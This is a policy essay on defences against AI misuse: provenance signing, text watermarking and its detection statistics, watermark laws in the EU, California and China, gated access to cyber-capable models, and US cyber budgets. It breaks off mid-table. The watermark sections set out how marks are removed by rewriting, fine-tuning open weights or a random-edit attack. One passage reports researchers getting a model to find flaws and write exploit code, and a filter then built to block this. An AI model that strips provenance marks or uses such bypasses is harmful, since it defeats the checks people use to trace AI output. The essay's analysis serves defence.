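Hospitals are slow to install patches because a patch might stop a machine that a patient depends on, and because the manufacturer may have to approve it first. ARPA-H is working on this problem through UPGRADE, a programme worth more than $50 million that it announced in 2024. Researchers build virtual copies of a hospital's equipment so that staff can test a patch without risking a patient. If the programme works, hospitals will be able to install patches faster, a step that AI companies have not addressed.

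Old equipment also needs defences that don't rely on a patch. A hospital can separate its scanners from the internet and from office computers, so an infected email attachment can't reach the scanners. It can also require a second proof of identity at login and keep offline backups. These measures are familiar and mostly cheap, and they work against flaws nobody has found yet.

Small organisations often have no one to carry out cyber defence measures. Nouri (2025) says in *To defend against malicious AI* that small utilities, schools and local governments need tested tools, installation instructions and public support. When the US communications regulator offered schools and libraries $200 million over three years for cyber security, applicants asked for $3.7 billion.

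For the smallest organisations, a shared engineer may help more than another tool. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of which serve a few thousand people or fewer. If each engineer looked after 20 systems and cost an assumed $150,000 a year, covering the whole country would take 2,500 engineers and $375 million a year. Hiring that many would take several years, so a government could start with the systems whose failure would leave a hospital without water.

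## Is it better to prove what is authentic or to mark what is AI-made?

Someone could clone a mayor's voice and tell residents that the tap water is poisoned, and better-patched computers would not prevent it. There are two main technical defences against such fakes. People who make genuine recordings can attach proof of origin, or AI companies can mark what their models produce. Open-source advocates should find proof of authenticity easier to accept, because people who publish models would not have to do anything.

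### How a camera signs a picture

The leading standard for proving origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel.
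2. It attaches a record of details such as the time and the type of camera, and signs the hash and the record with a secret key stored in its hardware.
3. An editor at the newspaper crops the picture. The editing program adds an entry describing the change, links it to the camera's record and signs it with its own key.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks each signature against a list of trusted certificates. If anyone has altered the picture without recording it, the hashes no longer match.

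An AI program can use C2PA to sign a statement that it made a file, so the standard can also label fakes whose makers cooperate.

A signature shows which device or program signed a file, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real. A photographer can stage a flood or photograph a screen. People can also exploit flaws in cameras. In September 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

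More often, the record gets lost, because many websites compress pictures on upload and throw away the attached data. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video, made with OpenAI's Sora and carrying C2PA credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. Few devices sign pictures in the first place, though Google's Pixel 10 phone has done so by default since 2025.

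An attacker gains more by removing an AI mark than by removing a signature. Without its mark, a fake looks like any other unmarked picture, which is what a forger wants, whereas removing the signature from a genuine photograph only leaves a picture that nobody vouches for.

### How a watermark test works

A text watermark relies on the many places where a writer could use either of two words. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A model normally makes such choices with a random number, while a watermarked model uses a secret key and the few preceding words, so it picks "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in another. Readers see nothing odd, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it too often to be a coincidence.

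In a simplified version, the key favours one of two equally good words at each choice. A person who doesn't know the key picks the favoured word about half the time, while a watermarked model picks it, say, 65% of the time. If a passage contains n choices and g of them match the key, the detector computes

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. For 130 matches out of 200, z is about 4.2. The table gives the probability that unmarked text would match the key at least as often.

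| Passage | Choices | Matches expected | Probability without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 200 | 130 | About 1 in 70,000 |
| Short extract | 20 | 13 | About 1 in 8 |
| Half the choices rewritten | 200 | 115 | About 1 in 50 |
| Every choice rewritten | 200 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

The short extract matches the key at the same rate as the whole passage, but 20 choices are too few to rule out luck. Rewriting weakens the pattern, and in practice weakens it more than the table shows, because it also changes the preceding words that the key depends on.

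Some text has hardly any room for a watermark because the model has few words to choose from. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right. Computer code allows fewer choices than an essay, and a model that proofreads an essay chooses few of its words. But if someone writes an essay in Polish and Claude translates it into English, Claude chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the watermark. Anthropic accepts that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, so a watermark would be poor evidence that a student had cheated.

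Watermarks on images and sound work on the same principle, with small changes to pixels or sound waves in place of word choices.

### When the user controls the model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watermark an answer before the user sees it. If the company publishes the weights, the user runs the program that picks the words and can leave out the watermark. The first release of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, added a hidden watermark after generating each image, and users could turn this off by deleting one line of code.

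The developer therefore has to train the watermark into the weights, as *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains, so that the model produces marked text however the user runs it. Further training can gradually remove this kind of watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) simulates an attacker who doesn't know where the watermark is and trains the model on ordinary web text. Its detectors are set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. *OpenMarkX* allows 5%, which makes detection easier, so the two papers' results aren't directly comparable.

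| Watermark | Extra training steps | Share of marked text still detected |
|---|---|---|
| WoE, on two models | 1,000 | 60% and 66% |
| GaussMark, same test | 1,000 | 39% and 37% |
| KGW-D, same test | 1,000 | 17% and 19% |
| OpenMarkX's own method | 300, then 1,500 | 70%, then 37% |
| Best rival in the OpenMarkX test | 300, then 1,500 | 48%, then 23% |

Even the best of these results would cause problems on a large website. Suppose the site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them from the marked model. A detector that catches 60% of those finds 6,000. If it also flags 1% of the other posts, it wrongly flags 9,900, so more than 60% of the flagged posts would be false alarms.

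*MarkTune* (2025) describes a training method that brings watermarks in open weights close to the quality of those a company adds on its own servers, and reports that they are robust to editing and to attacks on the weights. But *OpenStamp* (2026), which introduces another improved method, found that every watermark it tested on Meta's Llama 2 weakened as training continued. Its longest test used about 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on a model with seven billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which one modern data-centre chip can do in a few hours for perhaps $10 in rental fees.

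Forgers can avoid watermarks by using one of the many capable open models that have none and that nobody can recall. Requiring watermarks therefore creates a hard engineering problem for open developers, while the most determined forgers can still use other tools.

### Can any watermark survive?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues, proves that a watermark can't resist every attacker, given two fairly mild assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether an answer is still good, which is usually easier than writing one, and to make small random changes that often keep it good. Without needing the watermark's key, the attacker changes a phrase, keeps the change if the answer is no worse, and repeats. After enough changes, the text is close to a random choice among all the good answers. A usable detector can't flag most good answers, since people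 write good answers too, so it will probably miss this one.

Watermarks can still be useful despite the proof, because the attack takes many small changes and most people who pass off AI text as their own won't make them. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked text and found that they needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. That is good enough to catch a lazy spammer who posts long articles, but it would do little to stop someone from forging a short message from a mayor.

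A town hall's digital signature on its own announcements would do more to expose forgeries than labels on AI-made videos would, because a forger can make any video but can't sign it with the town hall's key.

### The costs of signing

A signed record can expose the person who made it. Someone who films police beating a protester may not want the file to contain the time, the place and a certificate that can be traced to one phone. C2PA doesn't require the photographer's name, and programs can remove some details, but a user has to know the details are there. A government could also demand signed media to identify critics. Newspapers and public agencies face much less risk, since they want people to know who published their pictures.

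The other danger is that people stop believing genuine pictures that have no signature. Suppose 10% of the pictures in circulation are fake, and none of the fakes has a valid signature. If cameras sign 10% of the genuine pictures, an unsigned picture has about an 11% chance of being fake. If they sign 90%, the chance rises to 53%. Viewers then have good reason to doubt genuine footage from a witness whose old phone can't sign it. A politician caught on an unsigned recording can exploit that doubt by calling the recording AI-generated.

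Signing works best for sources that can always sign. If a health ministry signs every video it publishes, people can reasonably ignore an unsigned one that claims to come from the ministry. It would be unreasonable to apply the same rule to a video from a war zone, because the person who filmed it may not have been able to sign it.

### What the law requires

Companies have a commercial reason not to mark text voluntarily. OpenAI had a working text watermark for ChatGPT but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that nearly a third of surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. A legal duty removes that disadvantage, at least among companies that obey it. By December 2026, the European Union, California and China all had such duties.

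| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks on older systems' output | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Machine-readable mark | Required | Required | Required, in the file's attached data |
| Visible label | Required for deepfakes, with exceptions | Users must have the option | Required where content could mislead |
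| Online platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must show provenance data from 2027 | Must check for marks and label content |
| Open models | Duty on complete systems, not bare models | Duty on sites that host weights from 2027 | No separate rule |

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that offer generative AI systems must mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-made. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026). Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must label them visibly.

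A voluntary code published on 10 June sets out how to comply. The experts who drafted it concluded that no single technique was enough. In the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the watermark is a backup in case somebody strips the signed data from a file. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says that the final code generally requires at least two layers of marking, but accepts one for free-form text, which has nowhere to store attached data. Text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. By 2 February 2027, companies must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a journalist doesn't have to try each company's detector.

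Some critics thought the watermarks would make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is the reason for the 200-token threshold (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

The first draft of the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content called for open-weight developers to encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final code only encourages this, which Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content EU publishes Code of Practice* (2026) calls a significant change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that open-source licensing doesn't exempt a complete AI system from Article 50, but that somebody who publishes only a model or another component has no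 duty under it.

For example, a laboratory that publishes the weights of an image model doesn't have to mark anything, but a start-up that builds a picture app on those weights has to mark the app's output. Someone who runs the weights at home to make a deepfake for purely personal use doesn't have to label it, even if it ends up on social media, although other laws may apply. This division is sensible for open developers, but it leaves out the private user, whom a watermark can't reach anyway.

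The guidelines also require marks to withstand deliberate attacks, though only as far as current technology allows. A start-up that uses an open model could reasonably argue that no permanent mark exists yet. Regulators have had little time to test such arguments, because the grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December.

California's law applies to AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) lists their duties as a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, an optional visible one, and a free detection tool. Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of design requirements for large online platforms and covered providers* explains that from 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in what people post and show it to users. This could fix the weakness that The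 Washington Post found, at least for files that still have their provenance data when uploaded. Makers of cameras and phones will have a related duty for devices produced from 2028, so California will require tools for signing genuine media as well as marks on synthetic media.

California treats open models more harshly than Europe does. From 1 January 2027, a website that offers model weights to Californians must not knowingly make available a generative AI system that lacks the required disclosures, according to Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law*. Hugging Face is an obvious example. It isn't clear how a host should judge weights alone, since they can't add a disclosure to anything until somebody runs them. A cautious host might remove models that nobody has checked.

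A company covered by the law must also revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has removed the disclosure function, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*. Many open-source licences cannot be revoked, so this requirement is the kind of rule that Ramaswamy and Perault consider a disguised ban. The threshold of a million users exempts most small developers, but not a large company that runs a popular service and also publishes its weights.

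China goes furthest in making platforms responsible. Under rules that its Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued in March 2025, a platform that finds a hidden mark must label the post as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user says they used AI, the platform labels the post as possibly generated. If the platform only detects signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected. A user can ask an AI service for a file with no visible label, but must accept responsibility for it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. These records make it easier to trace a forger who uses a public service, but they also reduce users' privacy. The rules place duties on AI services, platforms and users, so a Chinese company can still publish model weights without a watermark for people abroad to run.

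### A test in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns are among the easiest advertisers to regulate, because they are easy to identify and locate, and they have lawyers. Yet by 11 October, ahead of the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026), citing Poynter, put final spending on these ads at over 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

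The true share without disclosure may be higher, because researchers can miss an unlabelled video if the AI work is good enough. But some of the missing labels don't matter much. Campaigns used AI for everything from substitute stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. If all of these carried the same label, viewers would learn to ignore it.

Much of this silence was probably legal. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write special rules for AI in campaign advertising, and many state laws cover only deceptive depictions of candidates close to an election. The midterms are therefore good evidence that campaigns won't label AI content when the rules are patchy, but weak evidence about what a clear national duty to label it would achieve. Campaigns also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Walter Pasquarelli of Cambridge University, quoted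 by Uuk, points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something.

Hidden marks could in principle have identified AI-made material to voters without the campaigns' help. California began requiring the marks three months before the vote, but it does not require platforms to show them until two months after it. Marks are of little use to voters until platforms display them, and a campaign could still avoid them by running an open model.

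It would also be hard to tell how much harm better labels would have prevented. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that harms from AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

### What each side accepts, and what public money has bought

Some developers of open models have agreed to mark AI output when the duty doesn't apply to the model weights. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories to its code by the end of July, including Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which all publish open models, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Hugging Face were not on the list in September. Hugging Face has included Google's text watermark in its software library since 2024, so it isn't against all watermarking, but it lets users decide whether to turn the watermark on.

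Opposition is much stronger when a law would stop people from distributing unmarked models. In 2024 a California bill, AB 3211, would have required watermarks that were as hard to remove as possible and barred websites from hosting models without them. OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe supported an amended version, while open-source advocates attacked the bill as a ban on open models. The bill never got a final vote in the state senate. The 2027 duty on hosting sites revives part of that bill.

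Supporters of restrictions have reason to favour marking AI output, because it makes developers responsible for what their models produce. Some also want authentication, in which genuine media is signed, and Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for public research on it in 2025. Authentication is the more promising basis for a joint request, because it gives supporters of restrictions a defence they already want and requires nothing from open-source advocates.

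Governments have so far paid mostly for research, standards and tools. DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme funded software for spotting manipulated media and released some of it as open source. EU research grants helped pay for the InVID-WeVerify plugin, a free browser tool that journalists use to check pictures and videos. The European Commission also provides free icons for labelling AI content, and Freshfields reports that the Commission tested them on users in several countries. Icons with a word such as "modified" were noticeably clearer.

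Adoption has had less help. The BBC, which British households fund through a licence fee, helped to found C2PA and has used it to show readers how its journalists verified some pictures and videos. In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts published advice encouraging organisations to prepare for C2PA credentials. To follow that advice, a local newspaper needs software, a certificate, a safe place for its signing key and someone who knows how to use them. At an assumed $20,000 each, equipping 5,000 newsrooms would cost $100 million. A government could begin more cheaply by signing its own emergency announcements, the government messages that forgers have most reason to fake.

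## Can defensive programmes themselves concentrate power?

Some defensive programmes shift power, because somebody has to decide who may use a tool or whose behaviour to watch. This doesn't apply to every defence, since a town hall that digitally signs its announcements gains no power over anybody else. The clearest case of a defence that shifts power is gated access, as in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released their best models for finding software flaws only to vetted users. Supporters of AI restrictions tend to see this as a sensible precaution, while open-source advocates tend to see it as a few companies choosing who may defend themselves.

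### How somebody gets in

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, which the company introduced in October.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
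| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems and the like | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

An individual needs a paid subscription and a government photo ID. A firm applying for Red Team Access must run background checks on its staff and control their devices. If it has no recognised accreditation or similar proof of its work, it also needs two certified testers, evidence of recent work and a business registration at least a year old. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application.

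OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described a looser plan, which would admit thousands of individuals through identity checks and objective criteria. The company didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it offered its most permissive model to a much smaller group. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants, none of them a hospital or a utility. Eight were banks or investment firms, and the rest were technology and security companies.

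The tiers also provide very different levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports a test of requests for advanced security work, such as chaining several exploits together. The model in OpenAI's upper tier, Daybreak Red, answered 95% of them, compared with 2% for the version in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and 1.5% for the standard model. Most hospital security teams never need to chain exploits, but for an independent researcher who does, the lower tier is hardly better than the standard model.

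### Inside and outside Glasswing

The partners named at the launch of Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, as well as the Linux Foundation, which represented open-source developers. The June expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access.

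Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members this way makes sense when places are scarce, but it rules out a rural hospital, which has to hope that its suppliers are members. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so the hospital couldn't easily find out. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, but about 200 organisations, or at most one in a thousand, had access in June.

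Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but developers still complained about access. *У хакеров — ИИ последнего поколения, у защитников — модели попроще* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an August appeal by open-source developers, including Bitcoin developers, for early access to powerful models. Since October, maintainers have been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes Mythos models.

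Companies can also share what a model finds without sharing the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an attack. The company needs to know much less about the users of a service like this, so it suits a small institution better than a place in the top tier. A government could buy it in bulk for hospitals, though the hospitals would still depend on the company that runs it.

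### June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It created a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the scheme covered, using a classified test. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

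Ten days later the government used a different power, export control. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted defenders on 9 June. On 12 June it received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

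According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and those models found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

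Z.AI launched the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June and cited the ban as evidence that nobody could rely on American models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Two days later, about 100 security leaders urged the government to reverse the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders".

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

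Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 later in July. Francis (2026), in Palladium Magazine, considers it similar to Fable on benchmarks. The June directive could block foreigners from using two American products, but it had no effect on downloadable Chinese models. It also showed that a voluntary scheme gives little protection to a developer, or to the defenders who rely on its model, when officials can use export controls instead.

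### Who gained from the gate?

The argument for restricting access temporarily is that it gives defenders time to make repairs. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June, perhaps without safeguards. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Glasswing's members could start repairs in April, before any of those models appeared. Anthropic also expanded access as it had promised, in June and again in October.

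Some critics of restrictions now accept part of the case for them. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. A wave of serious software flaws became public in October, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize". That makes a head start for defenders look more valuable, although a rise in disclosed flaws could also mean that defenders were finding more of them before attackers did.

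The case against restricting access is mostly about who controls it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. A security firm with access can build products that a rival without it can't match, and the AI companies earn money from the access they ration. Each new model can also restart the process, so a company that eventually opens access to every model can still always decide who gets it first. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that OpenAI again began with a small number of approved customers when it released GPT-6 Cyber in November.

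Officials also gain power, and the Stimson Center worries that they could use access rules to punish companies that displease them. Before the June directive, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. The suspicion that politics influenced the directive is hard to test because officials published neither their evidence nor the standard they applied.

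Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers avoid closed models, where companies monitor users, and prefer open ones with the safeguards removed. On this view, restricting access to closed models mainly holds back defenders. The argument is strong once an open model matches the closed ones, but much weaker in the months before, when attackers have no open model as capable.

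Public money could concentrate power further. Francis wants the government to subsidise the most capable models and keep the full versions for itself and its partners, while the public gets weakened ones. Open-source advocates would object to this plan. Restrictionists who fear losing control of AI would also object, because the subsidy would pay for more powerful models.

Restricting access to a model for a few months is defensible if the model has no open equivalent. It is harder to defend letting the seller and a few officials run the restrictions without published rules or an end date.

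### Checking customers and watching the public

Any programme that restricts access needs somebody to check identities and keep records. Anthropic may ask an individual applicant for a live selfie, and with some exceptions it retains members' data so that it can spot misuse. Those records may describe unpatched flaws in a hospital's network, which would make them valuable to a thief. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the June directive pushed companies towards checking nationality as well. Such checks are harder to justify for everyone who uses a chatbot than for a few thousand security professionals.

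Part of the difference is that the same check works far better on a small group that has asked for something dangerous than on the general public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system reads the messages of 100 million people to find 100 who are planning attacks. If it catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, the police have to find 99 real plotters among about 100,000 innocent people. Now suppose a company runs an equally accurate check on 10,000 people who ask for a tool that writes exploits, ten of whom are criminals. It flags about ten criminals and ten innocent people, few enough for a small team to investigate them all.

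General monitoring also creates a system that a later government can use against journalists or strikers. Both camps have reason to fear this. Anthropic sought the Pentagon's assurance, among others, that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

Some defences can give a warning without identifying anyone. A sewage sample can reveal a virus in a city without showing who has it, if the sewer serves enough people. At least one system for screening DNA orders keeps customers' sequences private. When two designs protect people equally well, a public funder should buy the one that collects less data.

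### Research that helps attackers

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. A maintainer might make the same request on any working day. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks innocent programming requests more often.

Published research can also serve both defence and attack. Anthropic supported two public tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, that measure how well a model writes exploits. Officials can use such tests to anticipate dangerous capabilities, but a developer could also use them to train a model to attack better.

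Publishing flaws after a set wait partly addresses this concern. Researchers usually wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. For many flaws that were still unrepaired when Glasswing began, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details. Once it releases the full description, anyone can check it against the hash. Anthropic can then prove what it knew in April without having given attackers the details early.

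### Conditions both camps could accept

These disputes suggest five conditions for a publicly funded defence:

1. It publishes its results and tools, after a fixed delay if they would help attackers.
2. Small institutions can benefit without lobbying or a large security department.
3. It checks only people who ask for something dangerous, and deletes the records on a set date.
4. Any gate expires on a set date unless officials publish reasons for renewing it.
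5. The admission rules are public, and somebody independent hears appeals.

Restrictionists are most likely to resist the expiry date. But the companies that run the gates describe them as temporary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, refers to a "defender's window" before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. Once an open model can do the same work, a gate around the older closed model protects very little. Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months would be a reasonable starting point for the date, and officials could renew the gate if no open model had caught up. Supporters of a decades-long halt can accept this too, because an expiry date on a defence programme would not affect any law on training new models.

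The hardest part for open-source advocates is accepting any limit on access. Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that limited access might help in the short run, would probably tolerate a limit that had an end date. The two sides may find it easier to agree on appeals. Anthropic objected in June that the government had not followed a transparent and fair process set out in law, and applicants to Anthropic's own programme could reasonably ask for the same.

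The table shows how the conditions apply to Anthropic's verification programme, the 2 June order and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Anthropic's programme is private, but the order directs CISA to help local authorities and infrastructure operators get access to models like Mythos, so public money could pay for places in Anthropic's programme.

| Condition | Anthropic's programme | 2 June order | AI Cyber Challenge |
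|---|---|---|---|
| Open results | Partly; counts of open-source flaws and repairs | Not required; the model test is classified | Yes; finalists had to release their systems |
| Small institutions | Partly; individuals get the lowest tier only | Named, but with no new money | Free tools, little help installing them |
| No general monitoring | Applicants only, but with data retention | Yes | Yes |
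| End date for the gate | None | None | No gate |
| Public rules and appeals | Public criteria; Anthropic decides | Classified threshold, no appeal | Public scoring rules |

The White House could fairly easily improve the order by adding an expiry date and publishing a summary of what makes a model "covered". Providing money would be harder. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of who should get help. Its only funding step is to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws, but those hospitals need somebody to repair the flaws.

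DARPA's contest comes closest to meeting all five conditions. A restrictionist could object that attackers can also download the finalists' systems. The risk was modest in 2025 because the systems relied on AI models that attackers could already rent. As these systems improve, DARPA might reasonably let hospitals and power companies use the winning ones for a few months before publishing them. This delay would also be a gate, and DARPA should announce its end date before the contest begins.

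## How large is public spending on defence next to AI investment?

In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. The US government spends less than $7 billion a year on its civilian cyber agency and its main programmes for biological emergencies. The comparison depends heavily on which budgets it includes, and some of the best-known sums are proposals that Congress never approved. People usually quote figures like these to argue that society neglects defence, which may well be true.

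### The civilian cyber agency

The American fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026. The President requests a sum for each agency, committees of the House and Senate write their own bills, and an agency can spend only what Congress finally passes. Congress has given CISA, the cyber defence agency, sometimes more and sometimes less than the President requested.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress |
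|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2025 | $3.0 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2026 | $2.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 2027 | About $2.2 billion | Undecided; $2.4 billion in the House bill |

For 2026, the Trump administration wanted to cut CISA's budget by $495 million from the year before, and a House panel proposed a cut of $134 million, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Softens CISA Budget Cut to 4.6%*. House and Senate negotiators agreed on a cut of $268 million, according to *Homeland Security*, a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, so the administration got a little over half of the cut it wanted. Congress also required CISA to keep at least ten regional offices and one cyber security adviser for each state, according to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026).

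In April 2026 the White House proposed a further cut to CISA's budget for 2027. This is the $700 million cut that the Stimson Center cited as a sign of neglect, but the figure differs between budget documents. The White House summary listed $707 million, while CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) reported that another budget document suggested a smaller cut. Cybersecurity Dive found a cut of $386 million in CISA's own request.

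The $707 million and $386 million figures probably differ mostly because they start from different years' budgets. Taking $707 million from the 2025 budget leaves just under $2.2 billion, and taking $386 million from the 2026 budget leaves just over $2.2 billion. If that is right, the larger figure covers two years of cuts, more than a third of which Congress had already made. But press accounts differ even on the starting point. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) has the budget falling from $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion, a cut of $500 million.

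CISA's budget request would add $66 million to a programme that protects federal networks and make most of its cuts to the agency's work for everyone else. The agency would lose 867 positions, many of them already vacant, leaving 2,865 employees. It would have 71 fewer field advisers to help local governments and utilities, partly offset by 53 new state coordinators, and it would stop paying $45 million for outside training. It would also cut about 60% from a programme in which experts try to break into an infrastructure operator's systems and report the weaknesses, which could mean 240 fewer tests a year.

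Congress had not decided CISA's 2027 budget by early December. The House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the agency $2.4 billion and moves $100 million from earlier budgets to its core work. CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* reports that Democrats count this as a loss of $250 million, or nearly 10%. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposes the cuts, calculated in *House Republican 2027 Funding Bills Fall Far Short of What Is Needed* that the House bills reduce non-defence spending by 6% after inflation. By the Democrats' count, CISA would therefore do worse than most civilian programmes.

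The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own Homeland Security bill on 12 November. By then, Congress had passed a stopgap to keep the government running until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

CISA accounts for only part of civilian cyber spending. The Biden administration's request for 2025 included about $13 billion for cyber security across all civilian departments. Most of that would have protected the government's own computers, which helps keep citizens' tax records safe but doesn't help a hospital secure an old scanner.

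### Biological emergencies

Several agencies run American biodefence. The table lists five of the main civilian programmes with the regular budgets Congress gave them for 2024 and carried over into 2025.

| Programme | What it pays for | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
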